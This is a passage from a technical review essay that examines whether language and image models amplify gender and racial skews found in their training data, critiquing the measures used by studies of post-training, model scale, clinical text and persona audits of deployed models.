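The base model amplified the skew in its corpus by about ten points, and the SFT version dampened it by about four. The Instruct version seems to match the corpus only because the average distance does not account for the direction of the skew. In architecture and engineering, the published scores imply that women's share was about 19% in Dolma, 12% in the base model's text and 70% in the Instruct version's, so the Instruct version reversed the skew. In construction, the figures were about 13%, 6% and 23%, so the Instruct version only dampened it.

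The amplification in the base model may come partly from how it was measured. The corpus figure counts words in sentences, while the output figure counts whole responses and leaves out the mixed ones. Suppose every response contains two gendered words, and each is female 30% of the time, independently of the other. Then 9% of responses are entirely female and 49% entirely male, so female responses make up only 16% of those counted. The effect would be smaller in real text, because several pronouns often refer to the same person. The sentence counts may also be inaccurate, because "she" in a sentence about an engineer may refer to someone else, such as the engineer's daughter. And the study doesn't match prompts to similar passages in the corpus, which made such a difference for images.

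Decoding seemed to matter little. Differences in decoding and prompt type each explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. Temperature still affects individual probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7, as one setting did, would raise a 70% majority to 77%, but a change of that size is easy to miss among 220 very different occupations.

### A shift that the tuning data doesn't explain

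Thaler and colleagues suggest that more balanced tuning data raised women's share. In the examples used for the SFT version, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. In the preference data, the imbalance between male and female words was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones.

Balanced examples could move a model towards the middle, but they can't easily explain how a model trained on mostly male examples came to portray most engineers as women. The preference data is a better explanation, because training on preferences rewards the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. Even if both answers lean male, a model can learn to keep moving away from the more male one. The study doesn't test this. It also had the base model continue fragments like "The engineer works" but asked the tuned versions to describe a person, so some of the shift could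 be due to the different prompts.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through each stage of post-training. The model wrote 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations, given each person's job and education but not their gender. A second model read each story and inferred the person's gender. The odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

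The fine-tuning data contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, but most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither count explains the shift. The base model received a different type of prompt from the tuned versions, so the first jump is hard to interpret. The three tuned versions all received the same prompt, but the uncertainty ranges around their figures overlap, so the later increases are less certain than the steady rise suggests.

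Multiplying the odds that a character is a woman by the same number affects the skew differently across occupations. If the base model made 12% of the people in one job women and 88% in another, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would give 30% and 96%. This reduces the skew in the first job and amplifies it in the second, while the first job still has the lower share of women. The stories followed this pattern in one respect, since the model made characters women more often overall but carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women.

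### Associations that form early and stay

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined over 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. They found that bias changed little in post-training, which seems at first to contradict the results above.

The main measures were CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar test. The score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, after adjusting for length. In OLMo 2 1B, the scores rose most sharply in the first 6.82% of pretraining, around the time the model was acquiring general language ability, and then levelled off.

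To see whether the scores were related to the corpus, Yahia and colleagues measured how strongly words were associated in a sample of the training text:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u and v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two words appear near each other as often as chance predicts, and 2 if they do so four times as often. For a pair of sentences about "lazy" and "diligent" Italians, the researchers subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy". They checked whether models preferred the stereotype more often in pairs where this difference was larger, controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

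There was no such relationship before training. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was consistently positive on both tests in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and in OLMo 2 it lasted through post-training. This doesn't prove that the associations in the text caused the preferences, but the experiments that edited the pronouns in Pythia's training text support a causal link.

Post-training did change the strength of some preferences, but in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, the average preference for the stereotyped sentence rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 1B and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2 1B. Yahia and colleagues also copied internal activations from base models into their tuned versions and vice versa. The copied activations restored a disrupted stereotype about as well as the model's own, so tuning seems to have left the underlying representations largely intact.

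These findings are compatible with a large rise in the number of women, because the studies measured different things. In the example with 12% and 88% women, the model still assigns a higher probability to "he" for the first job and "she" for the second after the shift, so a test that counts stereotyped choices gives it the same score before and after. Other pairs, like the sentences about Italians, keep the group fixed and change only the description, so they can't detect a change in how often a model writes about that group. The tests reflect differences between jobs, while Thaler and colleagues' average mostly captures a general shift.

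The models and tasks also differed. Yahia and colleagues scored ready-made sentences, and post-training may affect a model's answers to requests more than it affects those scores. They conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining. This is reasonable for learned associations, but it doesn't hold for the share of women in an assistant's stories, which changed considerably after pretraining.

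They also compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of data. The pattern of scores across types of bias was broadly similar, but the effect of mixing was irregular. On StereoSet, a model trained only on Dolma scored 60.97%, and one trained only on another corpus, DCLM-Baseline, scored 61.92%. A model trained on a mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored 63.49%, higher than either. If models averaged the associations in their sources, its score should fall between the other two. But scores from training runs of a smaller model that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, so chance could explain much of the excess.

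### Diseases and patients

Two of the few comparisons that go beyond gender and occupation come from medicine. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often 89 diseases appeared near words for demographic groups in the Pile, the English corpus used to train the Pythia and Mamba model families. They then ranked the groups for each disease by the probabilities the models assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America".

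In the corpus, White was the most-mentioned racial or ethnic group for 87 of the 89 diseases. The models usually ranked Black or White people first, and their top group often differed from the one in the corpus. They also ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, although Indigenous people were second from last in the corpus for 86 of them. The models matched the corpus better on gender.

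Official US health statistics were available for 15 of the diseases. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the real prevalence in each group. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that the models lack grounding in medical knowledge.

That conclusion is doubtful because the statistics give the percentage of each group that has a disease, while the sentences are about the percentage of patients who belong to each group. Suppose one group makes up 60% of a population and 5% of its members have a disease, while another makes up 1% and 10% of its members have it. A member of the first group is half as likely to have the disease, but that group has 30 times as many patients. If a model's output stated that patients usually belong to the first group, it would be correct but would be counted as an error in the comparison.

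The same problem affects the comparison between corpus counts and prevalence, since a large group will have more mentions even if its members are healthier. Comparing the corpus with the models avoids this problem, but the counts are noisy. Chen and colleagues tried software that separates "white" as a description of people from phrases like "white blood cells", but found it too slow for a corpus of this size. A model can learn the difference from context, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the counts rather than in the model.

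### A contradiction rate is not an amplification rate

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, makes a stronger claim. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT trained further on notes from MIMIC-III, a Boston hospital database. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black male" or "White male", and measured how the description changed the probability of words like "refused" and "agitated", using white men as the reference group.

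For each statistically significant difference in the model's use of a word, Soetan checked the direction of the difference in the corpus's notes of patients from the same group. A finding counted as a "reflection" if the directions matched and a "contradiction" if they were opposite. Of the 32 significant findings, 21 (65.6%) were contradictions, and Soetan concludes that the model's bias comes mainly from amplification rather than from its data.

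The test can't show amplification. In the notes, "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens for Black patients and 7.75 times for White patients, but ClinicalBERT gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for White men. If the two measures are comparable, this is a reversal. Amplification would be a larger difference in the same direction, which the audit would have classified as a reflection. So none of the 21 contradictions can be amplification, and the audit doesn't report how many of the 11 reflections were.

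It's also not clear that the contradictions amount to reversals. If each of the 32 findings had an even chance of going either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would occur about 11% of the time. The findings also overlap, since the same words recur for several groups, which weakens the evidence further. The audit counts 32 significant findings, but its tables list only 17.

The corpus rates for smaller groups seem to rest on very little text. All the non-zero rates for Asian patients are multiples of 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests a sample of about 2,100 tokens, where each use of a word adds 4.76 to its rate. "Agitated" had a rate of zero for Asian patients and 4.38 for White patients. At the White rate, one would expect 0.9 occurrences in a sample that small, so finding none is unsurprising. Some figures also conflict. The main results give "compliance" a higher rate for Black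 patients than for White patients (7.69 against 5.17), while the audit's appendix gives a lower one (6.43 against 8.21). Since the classification depends only on the direction of the difference between groups, an error like this could turn a contradiction into a reflection.

The audit also has a version of the caption problem. Soetan grouped the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, but ClinicalBERT learned only from the text of the notes. If a note about a Black patient who refused treatment never mentions race, it raises the count for Black patients without teaching the model any link between "Black" and "refused". A fairer comparison would use only notes that state the patient's race, in sentences similar to the test sentences.

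### What co-occurrence counts can stand for

Counts do help predict what a model will learn. In the largest study of this kind, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, automatically labelled almost 200 million people in the images of an earlier LAION release. They counted how often men and women appeared with different categories of words in the captions. A straight-line fit based on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion trained on the dataset.

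Girrbach and colleagues' result, like the correlations in OLMo and Pythia, supports using counts to predict which categories will be more male or female. But a good fit, like a high correlation, doesn't show whether a model amplifies the associations in its data.

Measuring amplification requires the rate for the particular wording a model receives, and a simple count averages over every wording in the corpus:

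share of women for a job = Σ (share of captions with each wording × share of women for that wording)

The published figures imply that about half of LAION's captions for images of engineers gave the person's gender, since 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. The 25% figure correctly describes the corpus, but a model that matched its data exactly would produce it only if its prompts mentioned gender as often as the captions do.

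Researchers can sometimes find the right training-data rate to compare outputs with by searching for captions that resemble the prompt. This is harder when an assistant is asked to write a 300-word story about a mechanic, because the pretraining corpus may contain few passages that begin with such a request. The closest substitutes might be novels, news reports or the example answers used in post-training. The share of mechanics who are women may differ among these sources, so the same stories could count as amplification compared with one source and dampening compared with another.

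## Does amplification grow with model size?

Larger models often score higher on tests of bias. This doesn't establish that they amplify their data more, because a larger model may only be learning the rates in its corpus better. Suppose women are 30% of the engineers in a corpus, and two families of base models trained on it each come in three sizes:

| Women among the model's engineers | Small | Medium | Large |
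|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 45% | 38% | 30% |
| Family B | 35% | 25% | 15% |

In both families, larger models are further from an even split, so a bias score based on that distance would rise with size in both. In family A, the small model has hardly learned the skew and the large one reflects it exactly, so no model amplifies it. In family B, the medium model is already past the corpus rate and the large one is 15 points past it. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the corpus rate of 30%.

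In theory, base models are more likely to follow the family A pattern. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model matches the corpus's own rate, and larger models generally reach a lower loss, so extra capacity should shrink errors in both directions. Amplification in Hall and colleagues' image classifiers rose again at high capacity, but those networks had to give one answer per picture. Biderman and colleagues found a related effect in the Pythia models. About 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training text. Smaller models largely lacked this correlation, which suggests that larger models are more sensitive to how often terms appear.

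The main studies of model size don't compare models with their training data, so their findings are mostly about skew. Whether that skew amounts to amplification is still open.

### Pronouns, with and without instructions

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) examines whether larger models can avoid stereotypes when told to. The researchers tested eight sizes of model from the AI company Anthropic, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. All had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer.

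One test used Winogender, a set of sentences from Rudinger and colleagues' study of pronouns. In one sentence, a nurse tells a patient that a shift is about to end, and the model assigns probabilities to "his", "her" and "their" as the pronoun before "shift". The researchers calculated the correlation, across 60 occupations, between the probability of the female pronoun and women's share of the occupation in US labour statistics.

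| Prompt | Correlation with labour statistics |
|---|---|
| Question only | About 0.5 to 0.6, with no clear trend by size |
| Told to avoid gender stereotyping | Lower, but only in models with at least 22 billion parameters |
| Told to avoid it and to reason first | Close to 0 at 175 billion parameters |
| Told which percentages to match | Close to 1 at 175 billion parameters |

The model reached a correlation of 0 mainly by using "their". When it used a gendered pronoun, its choice was roughly random. For the result in the last row, the prompt specified the correct percentages, such as a 90% chance of female pronouns and a 10% chance of male ones for nurses. A large model could therefore turn a stated percentage into matching probabilities, but the test doesn't show that it had learned the percentage.

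Ganguli and colleagues doubted that either extreme was the right target in general. They wrote that they "do not have a position on which outcome is better" because it depends on the context.

A correlation can't detect amplification, because it equals the regression slope multiplied by a ratio:

correlation = slope × (spread of the reference shares / spread of the model's shares)

If each of a model's shares moves twice as far from the model's average, the slope and the spread of the shares both double, so the correlation stays the same. For occupations with 20%, 50% and 80% women, a model that gives 44%, 50% and 56% has a slope of only 0.2. Model A earlier had a slope of 1.6, yet both models have a correlation of 1. The flat correlation in the first row is therefore compatible with amplification that grows, shrinks or never occurs.

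Further RLHF tended to push all the probability onto either the male or the female pronoun. This made the output much more one-sided but had no clear effect on the correlation, which was the reported measure.

### Stereotypes and admissions

Ganguli and colleagues also used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine social dimensions, including age and religion. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab, and the question is which one was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't give the answer, so the right choice is that it can't be determined. A score of 1 means every answer follows the stereotype, and 0 means the answers don't lean either way.

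Without instructions, the score stayed near 0 up to 22 billion parameters and then jumped to a maximum of about 0.2. At 175 billion parameters, telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced the score by about 43%, or by about 84% when the model was also told to reason first.

A model can score near 0 because it avoids stereotypes or because it hasn't learned them well enough to use them. The jump may therefore partly reflect when the models learned the stereotypes. There is also no corpus rate to compare the answers with, because the correct response is to decline to choose.

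In the third test, the researchers described a law student's grades, test score, sex and race, and asked whether a professor should admit the student to a popular class. They changed only the race and measured the difference in the probability of a "yes". Their reference was equal treatment, so they didn't use base rates.

Models below 52 billion parameters treated Black and white students about equally, whether or not the prompt told them to be fair. At 52 billion, the model was about 15 points less likely to admit Black students than white students without the fairness instruction, and about 5 points more likely with it. At 175 billion, it was 3 points less likely to admit Black students without the instruction, and 7 points more likely when told both to be fair and to reason first.

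The larger models could thus over-correct, but the amount of RLHF mattered as much as size. With the fairness instruction alone, the 175-billion-parameter model's bias went from 15 points against Black students after 50 training steps to 10 points in their favour after 1,000, reaching parity at around 600. An audit could therefore have found discrimination in either direction, depending on when training stopped.

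### Fewer errors, but more stereotyped ones

*Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (Tal, Magar and Schwartz, 2022) found that two tests of gender bias gave opposite trends as model size increased. The study used three families of older models that fill in blanks: RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5.

In the first test, RoBERTa and T5 filled in the missing word in sentences like "[blank] worked as an engineer". The score compared the probabilities of "he" and "she", after adjusting for how likely each pronoun was when the occupation was also hidden. The average preference for the stereotypical pronoun grew with size in both families. But a model that perfectly learned a male-dominated corpus would also prefer "he" for engineers, so this growth may reflect better learning rather than amplification.

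The second test gave all three families pairs of Winogender sentences that differed only in the pronoun. A model made a gender error if changing the pronoun changed its answer. Larger models made fewer such errors, but gender errors usually made up a larger share of their mistakes:

| Model | Share of errors due to gender | Share that followed the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 20% | 17% |
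| DeBERTa large | 32% | 29% |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 41% | 41% |
| T5 base | 16% | 9% |
| T5 large | 20% | 15% |
| T5 3B | 17% | 16% |

Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave in a more biased way. The share of errors due to gender can't support this on its own. If a small model makes 100 errors, 20 of them due to gender, and a large one makes 30, 12 of them due to gender, the share doubles while the number of gender errors falls by 40%. The shift from mixed errors to almost entirely stereotyped ones is more informative. It suggests that when larger models fail to work out a sentence, they rely on a more firmly learned association.

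### The same sizes on different corpora

If larger models learn their corpora better, the effect of size should depend on the corpus. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*. They trained BERT in four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, web text from Common Crawl, or both. They trained every model for 8,000 steps and kept the order of the data the same for models that shared a corpus.

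They measured the gap between "he" and "she" for 28 occupations. In models trained on Wikipedia, the gap grew slightly with model size. With Common Crawl it seemed to shrink, and with the mixture there was no consistent trend. If larger models generally exaggerated gender more, the gap would have grown in all three cases.

Ali and colleagues then compared the two corpora. "Professor" appeared with masculine pronouns significantly more often in Wikipedia than in Common Crawl. "Teacher" leaned masculine in Wikipedia and feminine in Common Crawl. But "nurse" was more strongly linked to feminine pronouns in Common Crawl, and most of the differences were not significant. The comparison covers only the corpora, so it doesn't show whether any model's associations were stronger than those in its training corpus.

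Other measures gave different trends for the same models. When the researchers had the models complete phrases about 50 identity groups, such as Muslim or elderly people, larger models generally gave more negative completions on every corpus. But after further training to detect toxic comments, larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences about these groups. Comments that mentioned gay people remained a problem at every size. These models are tiny and briefly trained by current standards, so the contrast between the corpora is more useful than any single trend.

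### More data instead of a larger model

"Scale" can also mean the size of the dataset. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared versions of CLIP trained on 400 million or 2 billion examples from LAION. Each model assigned one of eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and "gorilla", to each of 597 photographs of faces. In the largest architecture they tested, the share of Black men labelled as criminals rose from 14% to 77% with the bigger dataset, and the share of Black women rose from 21% to 41%.

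A follow-up included smaller designs and found the opposite trend in them. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, report that "criminal" labels became less common in these models as the dataset grew. Their figures for Black and white men show that the rate and the racial gap can move in different directions:

| Model | Black men labelled criminal, 400M → 2B | White men | Gap |
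|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 12% → 77% | 8% → 61% | 4 → 16 points |
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 89% → 49% | 63% → 27% | 26 → 23 points |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 99% → 80% | 89% → 33% | 10 → 46 points |

In the larger model, most of the increase affected white men too. In ViT-B-32, the label became rarer for both Black and white men, but the gap between them widened by 36 points. ViT-B-32 would look like an improvement if only the rate for Black men were reported.

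The larger dataset also differed in content. The 2023 audit found that hateful, targeted or aggressive captions rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, and LAION's developers had relaxed the filter that removes captions that don't fit their images. A more biased model may therefore be reflecting the change in its data. According to the follow-up itself, a different choice of labels could also easily reverse the results.

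Two related findings are compatible with better learning. Girrbach and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same change of dataset doubled gender skew in this type of model. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that dataset size predicted how closely the pattern of traits that models read into faces resembled the human pattern, which doesn't show that the models exaggerated human biases.

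### Results from newer models

In 2026, three studies extended this work to more recent language models, with mixed results.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) found in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* that the effect of model size on bias depends on whether the test questions are isolated or comparative. An isolated question might be whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, with a separate question about James. The comparative version would be which of the two the school should hire. The researchers put five benchmarks into both forms and correlated the size of the bias with the number of parameters across 12 models, for gender, race and religion.

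Nine of the 15 correlations were positive and significant with comparative questions, but only one was with isolated questions. For gender, the correlation on the hiring-style benchmark, DiscrimEvalGen, was 0.82 with comparative questions and 0.02 with isolated ones.

The measure ignores the direction of the preference. On DiscrimEvalGen, the models mostly favoured women, so a stronger preference there does not mean a stronger traditional stereotype. A forced choice can also turn a slight preference into a consistent one. Asking the models to reason first made the comparative preferences much stronger, and Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that larger models reason their way to a biased choice more effectively. The 12 models come from several families, so differences in their training may explain some of the correlation.

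In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) compared bias in larger and smaller models on subjects other than gender and occupation. They inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into sentences whose wording already determined the correct label. For example, a sentence reporting that someone's funding claims collapsed under scrutiny should be labeled "not credible" whoever is named. Across 1.9 billion data points from 16 models, the average bias was 0.105 in larger models and 0.076 in smaller ones.

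But these numbers are standardised scores, not differences in probability. For each sentence, the researchers divided a name's effect by the standard deviation across all names, then averaged the results over many sentences. A model whose answers barely change with the name can therefore score as high as one whose answers change a lot, provided it ranks the names in the same way. The higher score in larger models may mean that they favour the same countries more consistently, as one would expect if they had learned the countries' reputations better.

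In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) ran BBQ on three families of small models with 135 million to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size in every family (from 49% to 89% in Qwen3, for example), but the rate of biased answers didn't follow a consistent pattern.

They also tested quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Of 50 quantized versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when the answer was in the text. In the most extreme case, biased answers fell by 15.1 points and these incorrect "unknown" answers rose by 16.0. The same problem affects comparisons by size, since a model's bias score can fall just because it answers fewer questions.

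When Paxton and colleagues removed the "unknown" option, larger Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models tended to give more counter-stereotypical answers to negatively worded questions but more stereotypical answers to other questions.

### Why the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible once it is clear what each score treats as unbiased.

| Study | What a score of zero means | Result as size grows |
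|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, pronouns | No correlation with the workforce | No trend without instructions |
| Ganguli and colleagues, BBQ | No lean towards stereotyped answers | Rises above 22 billion parameters |
| Tal and colleagues, blanks | Job equally linked to "he" and "she" | Rises |
| Tal and colleagues, sentence pairs | Pronoun never changes the answer | Falls |
| Ali and colleagues, pronouns | Job equally linked to "he" and "she" | Depends on the corpus |
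| Marcuzzi and colleagues | Both groups treated equally | Often rises in comparisons, rarely otherwise |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | No name consistently favoured | Rises |
| Paxton and colleagues | No biased answers | No simple trend |

Larger models learn more associations and are better at using the information in a sentence. If a question contains the answer, the second ability reduces errors, as in Tal and colleagues' sentence pairs. If it doesn't, a model often has only the association to use, and the skew may grow. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that the difference between comparative and isolated questions disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to answer.

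Small changes in wording also affect the results. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a study of the Gopher family of models, measured links between 76 occupations and 28 gendered terms. Bias fell slightly as the models got larger when the test sentence used "was" but not when it used "is". Overall, bias had no consistent relationship with model size.

None of the zero points in the table is the rate in the training corpus, so each result could come from models that learn a skew, like family A, or models that exaggerate it, like family B.

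### How to measure the effect of size

A sound test would start with base models of one family, trained on the same corpus in the same order. Pythia comes close, with eight model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens and has 154 saved copies. The larger models use lower learning rates, so size is not quite the only difference.

Researchers would then choose prompts that resemble passages in the corpus and count how often women appear in those passages. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) used word counts from the Pile, Pythia's corpus, to remove test sentences containing words that often appear near gendered ones, then tested Pythia and other models on the rest. To measure amplification, researchers would instead need sentences with a range of known corpus rates, including strongly skewed ones.

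For each prompt, they would read the probabilities of "he" and "she" directly from the model. A single answer discards most of this information and depends on the decoding rule. They would then fit a line for each model size:

ln[m / (1 − m)] = a + b × ln[c / (1 − c)]

Here c is women's share in the matching passages, and m is the model's probability of "she" divided by its total probability for "she" and "he". If the slope b rises from 0.4 to 1 with model size, larger models are learning the corpus statistics more accurately. If it rises from 1 to 1.5, amplification is growing. The intercept a captures any general shift towards one gender.

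Errors in the corpus counts would pull the slope towards zero, so a measured slope of 0.9 could hide slight amplification. But if models of every size are tested with the same prompts and counts, random errors shrink all the slopes by about the same proportion, and the trend across sizes should remain.

Researchers should also train several models of each size with different random seeds, because differences between runs as large as those Yahia and colleagues measured could create a false trend across three or four sizes. Finally, they should post-train each model in the same way and repeat the test, to separate the effect of post-training from the effect of size.

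| Condition | Studies of size that meet it |
|---|---|
| One corpus and one family | Ali and colleagues; Biderman and colleagues |
| Base models | Ali and colleagues and Tal and colleagues, in their pronoun tests; Biderman and colleagues; Elbouanani and colleagues, for some models |
| Probabilities instead of single answers | Ganguli and colleagues, for pronouns and admissions; Tal and colleagues, for blanks; Ali and colleagues, for pronouns; Elbouanani and colleagues |
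| Corpus rates for matched prompts | None |
| Regression slope at each size | None |
| Several training runs per size | None |
| Separate test of post-training | Elbouanani and colleagues, in part; Ganguli and colleagues varied its length |

Elbouanani and colleagues found a lower average bias in instruction-tuned models than in base models (0.346 against 0.432), but the difference was small relative to the variation in scores. Ganguli and colleagues' shortest run already included 50 steps of RLHF, so their results include no base model for comparison.

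Measuring the missing corpus rates would cost the least, because Pythia's models and training text are already public. Repeated training runs would cost far more, especially at the largest sizes. Even a clear result from Pythia would only cover models up to 12 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the size of the largest model that Ganguli and colleagues tested in 2023.

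## Audits of deployed models against official statistics

Researchers who audit commercial models usually can't see the training data, so they compare the outputs with workforce statistics or with people's beliefs about the workforce. A model that exaggerates a skew relative to either of these may still match its training data.

### One typical worker per occupation

Van der Linden and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to invent personas for workers in 41 US occupations. Each persona had a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. The researchers used default settings, didn't mention diversity, and made each request separately so that a model couldn't balance one persona against the last. They collected 10,000 personas per occupation from each model (1,000 from DeepSeek) and compared them with US labour statistics for 2023. They report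 a total of over 1.5 million personas, although these sample sizes add up to about 1.27 million.

The models mostly produced one gender per occupation. In the median occupation, the more common gender made up 100% of personas from Mistral and DeepSeek, 99% from GPT-4, and 89% from Gemini. Mean gender entropy (1 for an even split) ranged from 0.15 for Mistral to 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the workforce. Someone who asks for one electrician won't notice the skew, but a company that generates a thousand to test a product may get only men.

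In most of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the majority gender matched that of the real occupation, but in 27 it was reversed. In 20 of those 27, a mostly male occupation became mostly female. Women are 23% of US chefs, but they made up 59% to 100% of the chefs each of the four models generated. Gemini reversed the most occupations, including engineers (15% women in reality, 78% in its output) and software developers (20% and 85%). Van der Linden and colleagues link this to diversity tuning. They cite Google's 2024 statement about its image generator, which is only indirect evidence about a language model.

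When they fitted a logistic regression to all four models together, the result was an S-shaped curve. Their published coefficients imply these values:

| Women in the workforce | Women among the personas |
|---|---|
| 16% | 3% |
| 26% | 10% |
| 36% | 30% |
| 46% | 62% |
| 56% | 86% |

The curve crosses the workforce share at about 39% women, not 50%, so an occupation with slightly more men than women can be mostly female in a model's output. Doctors, for example, are 46% women in the workforce but mostly women in the output of three of the four models.

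The curve misses the larger reversals. It predicts about 3% women among engineers, compared with Gemini's 78%. Gemini's overall result also depends on how much weight outliers get. The preferred method, which gives them less weight, puts women 7.6 points below their workforce share at the median occupation, while the ordinary regression in the appendix implies that they are about one point above it. Under both methods, the other three models exaggerate the differences between occupations, while Gemini barely does.

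### Race and pay

Averaged over occupations and models, White workers were under-represented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9. Hispanic workers were over-represented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

The figure for White workers is probably too large. US labour statistics treat Hispanic ethnicity as separate from race, so they count many people as both Hispanic and White. The models could also give a persona several labels but did so less than 1% of the time. Suppose that 80 of 100 workers are White and 20 of those 80 are also Hispanic. A model that reproduced all 100 people but labelled those 20 only "Hispanic" would produce 60 workers labelled White, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that White workers were underrepresented by 20 percentage points. The other three figures are less exposed to this problem.

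The shortfall of Black workers is smaller in percentage points but nearly total. At the median occupation, where about 11% of real workers are Black, the fitted share of Black personas was 0.3%. Black personas appeared mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's output. The regression slope for Black workers is below 1, which normally indicates dampening, but here the differences between occupations shrank because almost no personas were Black.

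At the median occupation, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek all slightly under-represented Asian workers. Large over-representation in some occupations raised the average. The Asian share of biologists was 87 percentage points higher in Mistral's output than in the workforce, and the Asian share of librarians was 82 points higher in DeepSeek's.

Gemini's personas were almost as racially varied within occupations as real workers (mean entropy 1.26 against 1.32), but their racial proportions were different. Gemini had the largest shortfall of White workers of the models audited, 44 percentage points at the median occupation, and 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

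The models didn't exaggerate every inequality. Across the occupations with usable data, men's median pay advantage was $7,592 a year in the official statistics but zero in three of the models, which gave men and women in the same job the same salary. This comparison covers only 11 to 24 occupations per model because it requires personas of both genders in each occupation.

Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that patterns shared by four companies' models point to shared causes, such as similar training data. That is plausible, but similar post-training could also produce the same patterns.

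### More women, in the same order

Chen and colleagues asked ten models for stories instead of profiles. Each model wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Every opening gave the main character's full name, and software inferred the character's gender from it. In every model, the median occupation had less than 20% male characters. The median is 47.3% in US labour data and 56.5% in ratings, published in 2003, of how strongly people associate each job with men. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five.

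The order of the occupations changed much less. GPT-4o mini's stories had a rank correlation of 0.59 (Kendall's tau) with the labour data, which means that about 80% of pairs of occupations were in the same order in both.

A model can reverse the overall skew and keep the order perfectly. Suppose a model multiplies the odds that a character is a woman by six in every occupation:

| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Women in the stories |
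|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 86% |
| D | 90% | 98% |

The average share of women rises from 45% to 74%, but occupation A is still the most male and tau is 1. This model may satisfy someone who wants more women in stories about engineers, but it does little for someone who wants a character's job to reveal less about gender, because women are still far more common in occupation D than in A.

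In all ten models, the order of the jobs agreed better with the ratings (tau between 0.46 and 0.74) than with the labour data (tau between 0.34 and 0.66). The comparison slightly favoured the ratings. For instance, they separate writers from authors, while the labour data combine the two and so can't be used to rank them.

*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) had already found that models' choices followed people's beliefs more closely than labour data. It gave four models sentences like "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. Either answer is possible, but the models pointed this out only 5% of the time. Their choices for "he" had a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings and 0.50 with the labour data. For "she", the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. The study also used jobs chosen for their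 strong stereotypes and only 15 sentence patterns.

Kotek and colleagues also concluded that the models amplify bias beyond both beliefs and the workforce, at least for women's jobs. Their comparison can't establish that, because the rate at which a model takes "she" to mean the nurse shouldn't equal the share of nurses who are women. If 90% of nurses and 45% of doctors are women, and the nurse and the doctor are equally likely to be late, "she" refers to the nurse with a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.45), or 67%. A model that matched the world would choose the nurse 67% of the time, and one that always gave the more likely answer would choose the nurse every time.

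### Image generators lean towards men

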